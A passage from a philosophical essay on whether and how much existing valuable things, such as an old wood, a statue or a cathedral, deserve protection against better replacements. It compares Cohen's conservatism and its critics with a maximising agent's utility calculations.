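On this view, the agent should leave the wood standing when evidence is missing. Fox considers the objection that people will argue just as much over what counts as sufficient justification as they did over intrinsic value. He replies that it still matters a great deal who has to provide the justification, and praises New Zealand for recognising intrinsic values in its Environment Act 1986 and Conservation Act 1987. But he thinks such laws need to be clear about what gives a thing intrinsic value. According to Rolston, the US Congress also placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to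 endanger a species for development. It refused to let economic costs or benefits affect which species are listed, though in 1978 it authorised a committee that can allow a development to go ahead even if a species is lost.

The burden of justification matters in practice because one side often has better figures. Pister (1979), in *Endangered Species*, complains that biologists often defend a threatened habitat with vague reasoning because they have nothing better, while those who want to exploit it can easily put a dollar value on their plans. Benefits that nobody has measured may count for nothing if the biologist has to make the case, whereas the lack of measurements protects the habitat if the developer has to make it.

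A maximiser can copy most of this. Suppose a hectare of wood is worth 9, and telescopes on it would be worth 10 if they worked and nothing if they failed. Felling the trees gains 1 if the telescopes work and loses 9 if they do not. With p as the probability that they work, the agent should fell only if

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9

which means that p must be greater than 0.9. The maximiser demands strong evidence here because a mistaken felling would be so much worse than a mistaken refusal. If the hectare were worth only 1, a probability just above 0.1 would be enough. So the burden depends on the stakes, and a defender of the standing reason would presumably also want less proof for a less valuable wood. The two differ when the agent has no idea what p is. A maximiser must still use some estimate, whereas the standing-reason view lets it keep the wood until somebody produces evidence.

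Ties are awkward for the view. On the default reading, the agent should keep the trees in a tie, but the reason for felling them is then exactly as strong as the reason against, so the standing reason alone does not favour keeping them. One could add a rule that valuable things should be kept when the reasons balance. A maximiser can follow that rule without giving up any value, since both options have the highest total.

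Alternatively, the fact that felling destroys the wood might count against it in addition to the value lost, just as Ross's promise counts in addition to the good that keeping it would do. That would settle the tie, but it would turn the default reading into the premium reading. A maximiser can match that reading only by counting the act of destruction as a bad outcome in itself.

The view also bears on how an agent should respond after a justified loss. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise to help a person in distress should feel some compunction, rather than shame or repentance, and should try to make it up to the person they let down. Mason (2015) argues that people who have acted wrongly ought to feel bad because this is part of being respectful, not because it leads to good results. On Ross's view, the owner who fells a hectare for good reason has not acted wrongly,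 so compunction would be more fitting than guilt.

A maximiser can also grieve for the trees, and may have a reason to plant new ones. With the function √w + 2√k, another hectare of woodland elsewhere is worth about 0.05 when the agent has 100 hectares and about 0.11 when it has only 20. After felling 80 hectares, it therefore has more than twice as much reason to plant, but it would have the same reason if a gale had flattened them. Someone who accepts a duty of repair thinks that whoever felled the trees has an additional reason to replant, which might hold even if planting gave up slightly more value than the new wood added. It is less clear to whom the agent would owe this. Ross's promise-breaker can compensate the person he let down, but the agent has nobody to compensate if nobody else cared about the wood.

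Finally, some reasons may not count in favour of destruction at all. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz called a reason for not acting on certain other reasons an "exclusionary" reason. For example, a judge should set aside the fact that the defendant is an old friend, even though it would matter outside court. Similarly, one might say that the last man's enjoyment of destruction isn't even a weak reason for it. A maximiser can agree if it places no value on that enjoyment, but it has more difficulty when the excluded reason concerns something it values.

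Environmental philosophers disagree about what to exclude. James Sterba treats the members of all species as equals. He allows people to kill or harm other living things in defence against harmful aggression, or when they must to meet basic human needs, but not for luxuries. Under those rules, a fever hospital could justify clearing the hectare, but an observatory probably could not, whatever its value to astronomers. Paul Taylor also holds that every species has equal inherent worth. But as James Anderson points out, Taylor allows "maintaining a high level of culture" to justify overriding even the most basic interests of other species' members, so an observatory might well qualify.

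A maximiser could match Sterba's verdict by capping the value that astronomy can add, so that it never exceeds the value of the wood. But if its preferences are continuous, it would still accept a small enough risk of fire for the sake of more astronomy. Most owners accept such risks too, so a plausible exclusion has to apply only to deliberate destruction. That exclusion depends on how the agent acts as well as what it brings about, so a maximiser that judges only by how much woodland and astronomy there is at the end cannot reproduce it.

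### The sceptic's case

In *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, the biologist Jonathan Newman argues that defenders of nature misplace the burden of proof. He criticizes the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists say that their profession has a responsibility to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. He invokes "Hitchens' Razor", the maxim that claims made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. In his view, anyone who wants to base binding duties on intrinsic value must first show that ecosystems have it.

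Newman accepts the weak claim that people value ecosystems for their own sake, much as they value paintings, but thinks this creates only indirect reasons not to destroy them. Destroying a painting may wrong the people who love it, but not the painting. A stronger claim is that an ecosystem has value whether or not anyone values it, so that harming it wrongs the ecosystem itself. That would bind everyone, but Newman doubts that ecosystems qualify, because they have no consciousness, interests or unified welfare. A marsh can function well or badly, but it is not a subject that can be better or worse off.

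He also argues that even the strong claim would not settle conflicts. Suppose the managers of a rainforest reserve ban all clearing, hunting and extraction to protect the forest for its own sake, but an Indigenous community has lived there for generations and depends on using the forest for its livelihood and culture. Both the forest and the community have a claim to be valued for their own sake, and the idea of intrinsic value does not determine which should give way. The forest's value has little independent significance if the community's claim always takes priority. If it doesn't, the forest's defenders have to say which human interests must yield, and why.

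Newman and Fox mostly address different questions about the burden of proof. Newman wants evidence that the forest has intrinsic value, while Fox says what follows once people accept that it does, so one can agree with both. An agent that already values its woodland for its own sake has a reason to spare the trees without first proving the strong claim, because even under the weak claim, those who hold the relevant attitudes have such reasons.

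Newman's challenge is more serious for the claim that *everyone* has such a reason. On the weak claim, a neighbour who cares nothing for woodland has reason to spare it only for the sake of people who do care. If the last man does not care about nature, nobody is left whose attitudes could count against what he does. Anyone who still thinks he acts wrongly needs more than the weak claim. McCloskey's suggestion about the painting is an alternative to Newman's strong claim, because it allows a duty to preserve something that cannot itself be wronged. But part of Newman's challenge remains unanswered, because the suggestion does not explain where that duty comes from.

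Rolston (1993), in *Rights and Responsibilities on the Home Planet*, accepts that people will have to trade human values against biological ones, and says that adjudicating between them "is the essence of moral decision". This does not give Newman the principle he asks for, but a reason can be useful without settling a conflict. Managers who recognised both claims in the rainforest would look for a compromise, perhaps allowing subsistence hunting but not commercial logging. Rolston opposed sacrificing a tiger park to relieve poverty in Nepal, and sent $5,000 to one of the few hospitals in the region.

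Where no compromise is possible, defenders of the view need rules such as Sterba's or Taylor's, and these may conflict even in a case as simple as an observatory. Newman is right that we cannot work out which rule to adopt from intrinsic value alone. The maximiser has a similar problem, since its theorems require a rate of exchange between woodland and astronomy but do not determine what that rate should be.

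## The view that a better replacement is not enough

Suppose a forester offers to clear one hectare of the old wood and grow a slightly finer wood in its place. The old hectare is worth 10 to the agent, the new one would be worth 11, and for simplicity the new trees grow overnight. A maximiser accepts the offer. People who think the old trees' value is a standing reason against felling them can accept it too, because the new wood may give them a stronger reason to fell them. G. A. Cohen thought that a gain this small might not be enough to justify destroying the old trees.

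In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen, a Marxist firmly opposed to the British Conservative Party, used "conservatism" with a small c for this attitude.

### All Souls and the statue

The essay grew out of a dispute at Cohen's college, All Souls, Oxford. Michael Otsuka, who edited a later collection of Cohen's papers, explains in his *Editor's Preface* that Cohen was responding to a proposal that the college accept outside money. At a late stage Cohen replaced All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college because he feared readers would mock the argument as the parochial concern of an elite institution. Otsuka put All Souls back, and noted that by doing so he was preserving a thing of value that might otherwise be lost.

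Cohen spends most of the essay on what he calls particular value, the value a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is, apart from how much value it contains. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make one that is only somewhat better. He objects that this person treats the old statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", caring about it only for the beauty it holds. Cohen concludes that the person is treating a thing with value of its own as if it were only a means.

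Nebel contrasts this with a view that scholars sometimes attribute to Plato. In the *Symposium*, Diotima claims that all beautiful people share a single beauty, and that we should love this beauty rather than the people who have it. Cohen thinks this is a mistake, and that we should love the people and care about the statue more than about the beauty it shares with other statues.

A thing has personal value, by contrast, only through its relation to someone. Cohen's example is his favourite pencil eraser, which he was attached to although he did not think it especially valuable. An owner who learned to climb in a crooked oak might likewise keep it even if a forester would rate it worthless.

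Cohen also thinks people should accept some things as given, without trying to shape everything to their own purposes. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, quotes him as calling an attitude of "universal mastery" over everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". One of Cohen's examples is a man who gradually replaces the flesh of his body with artificial parts. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, builds a general outlook on this idea. He recommends looking first for what is good in the world as it is, including nature and inherited institutions, and only then working out how to improve it. He doesn't recommend keeping everything, since someone who affirms human life as a great good must also oppose whatever threatens it.

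### How large the bias is

Cohen did not think that valuable things must always stay. He called conservatism an "expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to avoid giving up things that have it. Ralf Bader, in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that Otsuka edited, writes the condition as an inequality. A new thing y should replace an existing thing x only if

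y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the strength of the bias in favour of x. This is the premium reading of "must justify", with Δ(x) as the premium.

Cohen declined to say how large Δ should be. In a 2007 draft, he wrote that philosophers like him care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) objects that the value of one thing relative to another is itself a philosophical question, and that people need the answer when deciding how to act. The philosopher Thomas Hurka replied in the comments that Cohen might be right about *exact* comparisons, which philosophers may be no better at making than anyone else. Even so, the woodland's owner needs at least a rough figure, because without one Cohen's argument establishes only that some gains are too small. If Δ is 0.5, the forester's offer is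 good enough.

Bader also points out that Cohen's conservatism sometimes requires people to save a thing, where an ordinary moral rule would only forbid them to destroy it. If a fungus is killing the old wood, and the owner can afford either to treat the wood or to let it die and plant a slightly better one, conservatism favours treating it. Rolston's view of species, by contrast, is that humans must not cause an extinction but need not prevent a natural one.

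Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism, so Bader reads him as saying that existing things have extra value, which an agent can add up and weigh like any other value. Bader objects that the replacement will also have this extra value once it exists. Suppose existing adds 20 per cent to a thing's value. The old wood, worth 10, counts as 12, and the planned wood counts as 11, so the owner should refuse the exchange. But if the owner accepts anyway, the new wood will exist and count as 13.2, so the owner should be glad of an exchange that they should have dreaded beforehand.

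On the same figures, the owner can make a mistake that it would then be wrong to correct. Suppose the forester offers a choice between a wood worth 11 and a wood worth 13. The owner should choose the wood worth 13, since 13 is more than 12. But if the owner carelessly picks the wood worth 11, it then counts as 13.2, and the owner should refuse to exchange it for the one worth 13. A defender of Cohen could accept this and point out that people who bought the wrong house and then made a life in it often have good reason to stay. But that reason comes from the life they made there, whereas the new wood in Bader's example has its extra value as soon as it exists.

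He also asks about bad things. If existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things seem to deserve extra hostility. A rubbish dump worth −10 would then count as −12, so replacing it with a new dump worth −11 would be an improvement. Once the new dump existed, it would count as −13.2, so a dump worth −13 would be better. That dump would then count as −15.6, so one worth −15 would be better still. After these three improvements, the dump would be half as bad again as the original. Cohen avoids this by applying the bias only to good things, but Bader wants to know what explains the difference.

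Whether the bias adds a fixed premium or one proportional to value also matters, especially for an agent that values many small things. Suppose every valuable thing gets a premium of 2, and a fire threatens one wood worth 10 and three separate copses worth 3 each. If the owner can save only the wood or the copses, the wood counts as 12 and the copses as 15, so the owner saves the copses, although they are worth only 9 without the premium. With a premium proportional to value, the owner would save the wood.

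Bader suggests giving up the idea that an existing thing has extra value. Instead, it would have a status that people must respect, or a value so closely tied to it that nothing else could have the same value. Nebel's proposal develops both ideas.

### Three grounds for keeping the old wood

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he denies that this is enough to justify keeping them. For example, a dress that belonged to Princess Diana may be valuable for its own sake because of who wore it. Suppose you lose it while acquiring another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. You might accept the exchange even though you care about dresses and not about units of value. Nebel doubts that you have more to regret than you would if both dresses were merely useful.

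Samuel Scheffler makes a similar point with Jill, a painter who wants to paint new pictures. She is not trying to maximise the amount of artistic value in the world, but she has no particular interest in preserving pictures either. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her own pictures to make another that she knows will be less valuable. Jill cares about particular works of art without being a conservative. Anyone who wants to keep the old statue therefore needs a further reason, and Nebel distinguishes three versions of conservatism by the reason each gives.

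In Cohen's version, which Nebel calls *existential* conservatism, we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, even when something equally or more valuable could replace it. This reason comes from the thing's existence and value, and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. McPherson also uses the name "existential conservatism" for his affirmation of the given.

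In *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), O'Brien argues that Cohen's own examples don't support this view over more ordinary theories of value, and offers a purer test. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is then destroyed. In a mirror-image history, the same thing begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. The past and the future are both endless, so the thing exists for equally long in each history. Anyone who still prefers the history without the destruction has some sympathy with Cohen. Quigley grants that people may have this preference, but he thinks it is too abstract to explain why almost everyone is attached to what they have. Cohen also held that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, but Quigley is not sure that indifference between the two histories would cast doubt on anyone's sanity.

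Scheffler's version is *attitudinal* conservatism. He distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Someone who dislikes opera can believe that an opera house is valuable without sharing a regular visitor's disappointment when it closes. In his view, valuing a thing partly involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it and seeing oneself as having reasons to cherish and preserve it, and those reasons are real when the thing is worth valuing.

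Scheffler holds that valuing involves attachment and that attachment requires acquaintance, which gives existing things an advantage. Nobody can be acquainted with a wood that has not been planted. The owner may be certain of loving the forester's new wood once it has grown, but cannot love it now. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler uses this conservatism to argue that our attachments to existing things give us strong reasons to want humanity to continue, since many of those things can last only if there are people to sustain them.

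Nebel's version, *object-affecting* conservatism, starts from the claim that value is unlike mass. If you replace a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object, no mass is lost. According to Moore, goodness works the same way, so nothing is lost when one good thing replaces an equally good one. Nebel thinks two other kinds of value matter more. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. Many things also have a good of their own, meaning that events can be better or worse for them. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and therefore to preserve it when that is good for it.

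On this view, the old wood and the new one matter separately, each for its own sake. Felling the old wood is bad for it, and the new wood's flourishing doesn't compensate for that, just as giving a present to one person doesn't compensate another whom you have robbed. Nebel also needs to explain why the new wood has no matching claim to exist. He relies on a principle that many philosophers accept about people, that it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. If the forester never plants the new wood, there is no wood for which that is worse.

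One might object that if existing is never better for a thing than not existing, then it can't be good for the old wood to survive either. Nebel replies that when we call survival good for a thing, we are comparing a longer life with a shorter one, not existence with non-existence. A person's life as a whole may be better for lasting longer, and he thinks the same can be true of a friendship.

### The test cases

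Nebel tests the three versions on a series of cases. The table shows what each version implies about each case, including the banknote from the first section. He does not discuss every combination, and the verdicts on the dress under attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism are extrapolations from his principles.

| Case | Existential | Attitudinal | Object-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging one $10 note for another | No reason to keep the old note | No reason | No reason |
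| Exchanging one of Princess Diana's dresses for another | Reason to keep the old dress | Reason if the owner is attached to that dress | Reason if a dress has a good of its own that is worth caring about |
| Preserving a sandcastle for ever | Reason to preserve it | No reason if people value it partly because it will vanish | No reason if lasting for ever isn't good for it |
| Exchanging a pleasant sensation for a slightly better one | Reason to keep the old sensation | No reason | No reason |
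| Exchanging a forged book of Aristotle for the lost original | Reason to keep the forgery | Reason to recover the original | Reason to recover the original if it is more worth caring about |

Cohen answered cases like the sandcastle by saying that it is in the nature of some things, such as bonfires and shooting stars, to disappear. Seana Shiffrin suggested that preserving a conversation or a musical performance indefinitely would destroy it or make it less valuable. Nebel finds this an awkward defence for Cohen, because anyone who lets the sandcastle go to protect its value is treating it as a vessel for that value. He also thinks that we would have no reason to keep a sandcastle for ever even if its value stayed the same.

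The other two versions deal more easily with sandcastles and other things meant not to last. Someone who values a pavement drawing partly because it will fade can be sad when it fades but have no reason to prevent it. On the object-affecting version, it may be bad for the drawing if someone scrubs it out before the artist meant it to fade, but not bad for it to fade on time. Nebel points out that his view doesn't depend on whether anything can be good or bad for a drawing, since if nothing can, his principle doesn't apply to it.

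Pleasure creates a harder problem for Cohen. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, but nobody thinks you should keep one when a slightly better one is available. Cohen could restrict his view to objects and institutions, but he would then have to explain why their value is a reason to preserve them when the value of pleasure is not. Scheffler can reply that people are not attached to particular sensations and at most value types of them. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, the loss would be regrettable in itself, though the loss of any particular pleasure would not be. His own explanation is that pleasure is worth wanting for the sake of whoever feels it, not for the pleasure's sake.

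The last case concerns the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Imagine that scholars find a forgery of it by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and that they could somehow exchange the forgery for the original. Cohen's principle supports keeping only the forgery, because the original no longer exists. Nebel makes the same point about All Souls. Suppose the college admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and its fellows could reverse all this the next day. Cohen would surely have wanted them to, but his principle gives some weight to keeping the record label and none to restoring the college. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favours a newly created thing over the restoration of an old one, and regarded this as a shortcoming.

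Attitudinal conservatism seems to do better, because the fellows would still be attached to the old college and not yet to the new one. But Scheffler said that attachment requires acquaintance, and the old college no longer exists. If the fellows are attached only to their memories of it, Nebel asks why a vivid idea of a college that has never existed should not give them just as much reason to create it. If it did, existing things would lose the advantage that acquaintance was supposed to explain.

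Nebel suggests tentatively that the original may have a claim to be restored if resuming its existence would be good for it, but that the replacement may have a claim too, and that the right choice depends on the case. Quigley objects that Nebel has made the cases too easy, because the forgery and the record label are plausibly *worse* than the originals. In a proper test, the replacement would be at least as valuable. Suppose someone felled the old hectare last week and replaced it with a wood worth 11, and the owner could reverse the exchange by magic. Quigley thinks that object-affecting conservatism would, if anything, favour the new wood, because the harm to the old one has already happened and the harm to the new one has not. It is hard to see how Nebel could avoid this conclusion without saying that things keep their status after they are gone, just as people may still owe respect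 to the dead.

Attitudinal conservatism has its own gap, because it doesn't account for reasons to preserve things we aren't attached to. Nebel says that he doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, but that it would be wrong of him to let them perish if he could easily prevent it. Scheffler's defenders can reply that losing them would harm the people who love them. But Nebel thinks he should save opera even if its lovers would come to love a replacement more and end up very slightly better off. He also thinks we would have reason not to destroy distant planets or patches of wilderness that no one has visited to make way for more beautiful ones, though nobody is attached to them.

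Quigley does not share this confidence. He says Cohen set out to explain an everyday disposition, which doesn't include concern for unseen planets. Most people with the conservative disposition eat factory-farmed pigs, whose claim to moral concern is much more secure than that of a planet or a painting. This is a fair point about what people are like, but it doesn't show that the unvisited wilderness has no claim. Nebel offers object-affecting conservatism as only one source of reasons to preserve things, and says attitudinal conservatism may also be true.

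How much object-affecting conservatism protects depends on which things have a good of their own. Nebel argues that dumping radioactive waste in an ecosystem is bad for it, and that bulldozing it is worse. But Newman, whose objections appear in the previous section, denies that an ecosystem can be better or worse off. If he is right, Nebel's view would protect the badgers in a wood, but any protection for the wood itself would have to come from another principle. Having a good of its own is also not enough for a thing to be protected. Things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party, but nobody has reason to want them to go well, because the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

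### Whether attachment deserves any weight

Explaining why people cling to what they have does not show that they should. If conservatism is only a habit, perhaps people ought to train themselves out of it. Quigley thinks that Cohen's remarks about accepting the given provide the missing justification. Someone who is always looking for improvements may have a worse life than someone who is content, even if most of the improvements succeed. Quigley gives the example of a married person who is always ready to leave for someone with similar but slightly better qualities, and who would therefore miss much of what makes a marriage good.

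Quigley bases attachment on familiarity instead of acquaintance. Familiarity comes in degrees, and people acquire it by paying attention to a thing over time, such as by rebuilding a car engine over a few intense weeks or living in a house for years. It also outlasts its object, so someone can remain intimately familiar with a childhood home after it is demolished. For Quigley, this explains why the owner has reason to want the felled hectare restored, and why that reason fades as memories weaken and the new wood becomes familiar.

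The account also applies to things that have never existed. Quigley imagines someone who has spent years designing a dream home down to the decor. He thinks it would be better to build them that home than a very different, slightly more valuable one, even if they would eventually prefer the other house. Nebel saw this kind of result as a problem for attitudinal conservatism, but Quigley welcomes it. He sees no sharp line between existing and merely possible things, though people are usually far more familiar with what exists. He also sees none between valuable and worthless things, so his account covers Cohen's eraser.

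This makes the bias a fact about people that any theory can take into account. Breaking an attachment hurts, and the capacity to form attachments is good for the people who have it. Quigley concludes that conservatism does not ultimately conflict with maximising value, as long as the maximiser counts these harms and benefits. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, similarly suggests that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value.

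Quigley admits that his justification is difficult to follow in practice. Suppose the owner works out that the new wood would be better, then refuses it because never accepting what one has makes people miserable. Much of the benefit of accepting what one has comes from not making such comparisons. Quigley considers two ways of modelling a more natural attitude. The owner might see the familiar wood as 1.2 times as valuable as it is, or might not consider replacing it until something about it became bad enough. An owner of the second kind would never have spoken to the forester. But Quigley insists that nobody should take anything changeable as completely given, because some improvements are too large to pass up.

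*Warrants to conserve* (2021), an article in *Analysis*, identifies four explanations in Cohen's essay for why we should not sacrifice valuable things. It rejects three and develops the fourth, which is that some of a thing's ordinary properties, or the value that depends on them, directly warrant conserving it. If the oaks' age were such a property, the owner could give it as the reason for keeping them, without adding that they were already there or that anyone had grown fond of them. The proposal is modest because it applies to only one type of value. A thing without the right properties would not be protected merely because it exists.

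### Things that nothing can replace

All these arguments concern replaceable things. Felix Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, focuses more on cases where no replacement is possible. He begins with the poplars at Binsey, by the Thames near Oxford. When they were felled, Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote a poem mourning them, saying that those who come later cannot guess at the beauty that was there. But the poplars have been replanted twice since then, and a walker today sees tall trees reflected in the river much as Hopkins did.

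The replanting restored what Hopkins valued if he cared about having a row of fine poplars on that bank, but not if he cared about the particular trees he knew, which nothing could restore. Westeren concludes more generally that how and why people value a thing affects whether they can replace it and how much they should regret its loss.

He adds that for a long time he mistakenly thought Hopkins's trees had stood further downstream, where only large stumps remained. He grew attached to the stumps on his walks and would have felt their loss keenly, though they had nothing to do with Hopkins. He thinks they had at least personal value for him, even though his attachment began with an error. Attitudinal conservatives would have to ask whether the stumps were worth valuing in the first place. Quigley's account avoids this difficulty, since people can become attached to almost anything.

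Westeren's practical concern is adaptation to climate change, which often means replacing valuable things with others that serve the same function or have similar qualities. This may be acceptable for many things, but he argues that governments should prioritize preserving those with irreplaceable value. His candidates include species, unique landscapes, significant places and ways of life. Reindeer herding among the Sami in Lapland, for example, is declining partly because of the climate, and he thinks its loss would matter even if future generations came to value completely different ways of life.

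Westeren's priority gives a different answer from Cohen's bias when an agent cannot save everything. Suppose the owner can rescue either a plantation worth 10 or an ancient grove worth 9. Cohen's bias alone does not favour the grove, because both exist. Westeren's priority does favour it if a nurseryman could grow another plantation just like the first but nobody could ever produce another such grove. The priority is not an absolute rule, because climate change will destroy many valuable things whatever governments do.

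### An agent with many terminal values

The agent in the earlier sections valued its 100 hectares at √w + 2√k and kept 20 hectares of wood. If existential conservatism raises the value of the standing wood by 20 per cent, the agent should keep about 26 hectares. An agent that cared about observatories only for the knowledge they produce would have no such reason to protect the ones it already owned. So the starting point matters here even if converting land costs nothing.

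This version gives the agent a reason to preserve every existing thing that is valuable for its own sake, including things it doesn't care about. An agent that values woods and knowledge but is bored by sculpture would still need more than a slight gain to justify melting down a fine statue. Adding new terminal values to such an agent gives it new reasons to want the hill, but doesn't weaken its reasons to preserve what is already there.

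Object-affecting conservatism also applies to an agent that doesn't care, but it requires the agent to sort its values differently. For each thing it might destroy, the agent must ask whether that thing has a good of its own and is worth caring about for its own sake. The badgers plainly qualify, and the wood may. Knowledge seems more like pleasure, which is good for those who have it. The agent can therefore weigh the astronomers' interests against the badgers', but the benefit to badgers that don't yet exist gives it no reason to create them for their sake. Even if it valued ten more kinds of creature, it would have no such reason to clear the hill for them.

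Only attitudinal conservatism makes the burden depend on what the agent personally values. An owner who has walked in the wood for thirty years has a reason to spare it that a buyer who has never visited lacks, though both may have to consider the neighbours who love it. The reason grows with the attachment and can disappear with it.

Placing terminal value on something is also not enough to give an agent this reason. The term √w in the agent's utility function represents how much it cares about having woodland, and would stay the same if every tree on the hill were replaced with an equally good one. Valuing, in Scheffler's sense, is an attachment to particular things. An agent could therefore place terminal value on a thousand kinds of thing without being attached to any particular thing, and so have no attitudinal reason to refuse the forester's offer.

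## Whether a maximiser can favour what already exists

An agent with no attachment to its particular trees may still have a reason to refuse the forester's offer. In the offer, the old hectare was worth 10 and the finer new one 11, but those figures may not have included the value of the old wood's history. If the agent values that history for its own sake, the old hectare might be worth 13, and a plain maximiser would keep it.

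Sass uses this point to challenge Cohen. He still defends a version of Cohen's conclusion, but he thinks many of the usual examples fail to support it, because the old thing may be worth more than its replacement.

### History as part of the value

The pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, one of Sass's examples, may be valuable for its own sake because of its part in that event. Picasso's *Guernica* connects people to Picasso, and perhaps to the Spanish Civil War, in a way no copy could. A maximiser can count this kind of value alongside beauty and rarity, add practical benefits such as what visitors learn and enjoy, and compare the total with the replacement's. All Souls might then be right to keep its old-fashioned traditions, because they have value in themselves and raise morale in the college. The same method lets the maximiser demolish a historic building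 that is full of asbestos and likely to burn.

Valuing history accounts for much of what Cohen wanted to explain, but it favours old things over new ones, which is not the same as favouring what exists. An observatory that opened last week exists just as much as the wood does, but history adds nothing to its value. A maximiser that values history also has a reason to plant oaks today so that there will be an ancient wood in 400 years.

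### Two buildings of equal value

To separate existence from value, Sass imagines an old building and a possible replacement that are worth exactly the same once every cost and benefit is counted. The old building is valuable for its history, its beauty and its place in the local culture. The new one would be valuable as a convenient office where people get more done. A maximiser has no reason to prefer either, but Sass suggests that it would be fitting to regret destroying the old building more than never putting up the new one. Perhaps, then, the reason to keep the old building is stronger. If so, it might still be stronger when the new building is worth 0.001 units more, and people should then keep the less valuable building.

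That last step works only if the reason is stronger by some definite amount. A rule that only broke ties would also favour the old building when the values were equal, but it would allow replacing the building for any improvement, however small.

Sass also considers a reply consequentialists could make to the whole example. On their simplest account, the strength of a reason to do something is the amount of value gained by doing it. If people ordinarily think about value this way, anyone who feels a stronger reason to keep the old building is judging it to be more valuable, regardless of the values stipulated in the example.

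He answers by separating the reason to preserve a thing from the reason to create it, and gives figures for a possible pattern:

| | Reason to preserve it if it exists | Reason to create it if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Old building | 98 | 90 |
| New building | 95 | 95 |

If neither building existed, people should put up the new one, since 95 is more than 90. If the old one is already standing, they should keep it, since 98 is more than 95. Sass then asks how valuable each building is. The new building is more valuable by 5 if a thing's value corresponds to the reason to create it, and by 1 if value corresponds to the average of the reasons to create and to preserve it. Either way, people have more reason to preserve the less valuable building. Sass admits that if value corresponded only to the reason to preserve, the old building would be more valuable and the maximiser would be right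 to keep it. He thinks this unlikely, since consequentialists usually think of value as something to bring about.

A maximiser could therefore accept all four figures and dispute only what to call "value". The more important question is whether the two reasons can differ. Sass argues that they can by comparing two choices about a cathedral. In the first, a town can keep its cathedral or replace it with a theme park, which would bring in money and give bored children something to do. Many people would keep the cathedral. In the second, neither exists, and the town must choose which to build. The new cathedral would be very like the one in the first choice and would eventually gain the same historical importance. To make the comparison fair, Sass imagines that permits delay the theme park until the cathedral would have gained that importance. In this case, it seems more reasonable to choose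 the theme park.

He finds the contrast even clearer with a war memorial. Tearing one down to build a theme park seems an insult to the dead, but a town that builds the park and puts up only a small memorial may have done nothing wrong.

Sass's explanation is that people owe their cultural heritage what philosophers call recognition respect, which means giving a thing its due weight when deciding what to do. Demolishing the cathedral may show disrespect for existing heritage in a way that declining to build one cannot. Other duties can override this one, such as when a town needs the site for a critical new hospital.

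A maximiser could reply that things gain value by existing, but Sass asks why this would be true of cathedrals and not of cinemas or states of happiness. It could also count respect as one of the goods to promote. Sass doubts that this would work, because producing as many historic things as possible isn't the best way to respect a heritage. But a maximiser could instead count each act of disrespect as a bad outcome, so that demolishing a cathedral would be bad in a way that not building one isn't. It still could not reproduce every duty of respect. If pulling down one memorial would stop vandals from destroying two others just like it, a maximiser should pull it down, while someone with a duty to respect memorials might have to refuse.

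Sass also argues from regret. It would seem odd for an executive to weep over the loss of a large and productive office if a slightly better one had replaced it, but not for an art lover to weep when a painter turned a good painting into a great one by painting over it. The amount of value lost cannot explain this difference, since the office may have been worth a great deal. But Sass mentions that the painter might miss features of the first picture that the second lacks, which suggests an explanation that a maximiser with several terminal values could accept. The new office does everything the old one did, whereas the great painting lacks something the agent valued, even though the agent gains more than it loses.

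### Mirrored Histories

People have already made the existing cathedral part of their lives, so it differs from the future one in more than the fact that it exists. *Conservatism Reconsidered* removes such differences in its "Mirrored Histories" case, the pair of endless histories from the previous section.

In Quigley's simplified version, a statue is the only valuable thing in the universe. In one possible history, it has always existed and ceases to exist today. In the other, it comes into existence today and lasts for ever.

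Because both histories contain the same statue, neither has the more beautiful object. The statue exists for an endless time in each, and one history is the mirror image of the other, so neither contains more of it. Nothing replaces the statue, so nobody has to weigh its value against a replacement's. A theory that ranks histories only by which valuable things exist and for how long will therefore rank these two equally. Anyone who prefers the second must be responding to something else, and the obvious candidate is the absence of destruction.

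Cohen's own cases cannot isolate this response. His old statue and its replacement are different objects, so a critic can always suspect that the old one has some unmentioned value. Historical value cannot explain the preference in Mirrored Histories, because it would favour the history that ends in destruction, where the statue is infinitely old at every moment of its existence.

People might prefer the second history because they imagine living after today and would like to have the statue around. To rule this out, O'Brien stipulates that the person choosing will coexist with the statue for their entire life either way. The statue either comes into existence just before they become conscious and lasts for ever, or has always existed and is lost just after they lose consciousness.

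Another possible explanation is that people like things to get better over time. The first history goes from something to nothing and the second from nothing to something, so a person with this preference would choose the second even if they didn't care about destruction as such. O'Brien claims only that, for readers who share Cohen's attitude, the case favours Cohen's view over a wide range of rivals.

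Mirrored Histories does not count against maximising either. A maximiser assigns numbers to outcomes, and an outcome can be a whole history, including what ceased to exist in it. If an agent thinks the history with the destruction is worse, it can give that history a lower number. The case is a problem for theories of value that ignore destruction, and a maximiser need not accept any of them.

### An agent that wants a gain of ten

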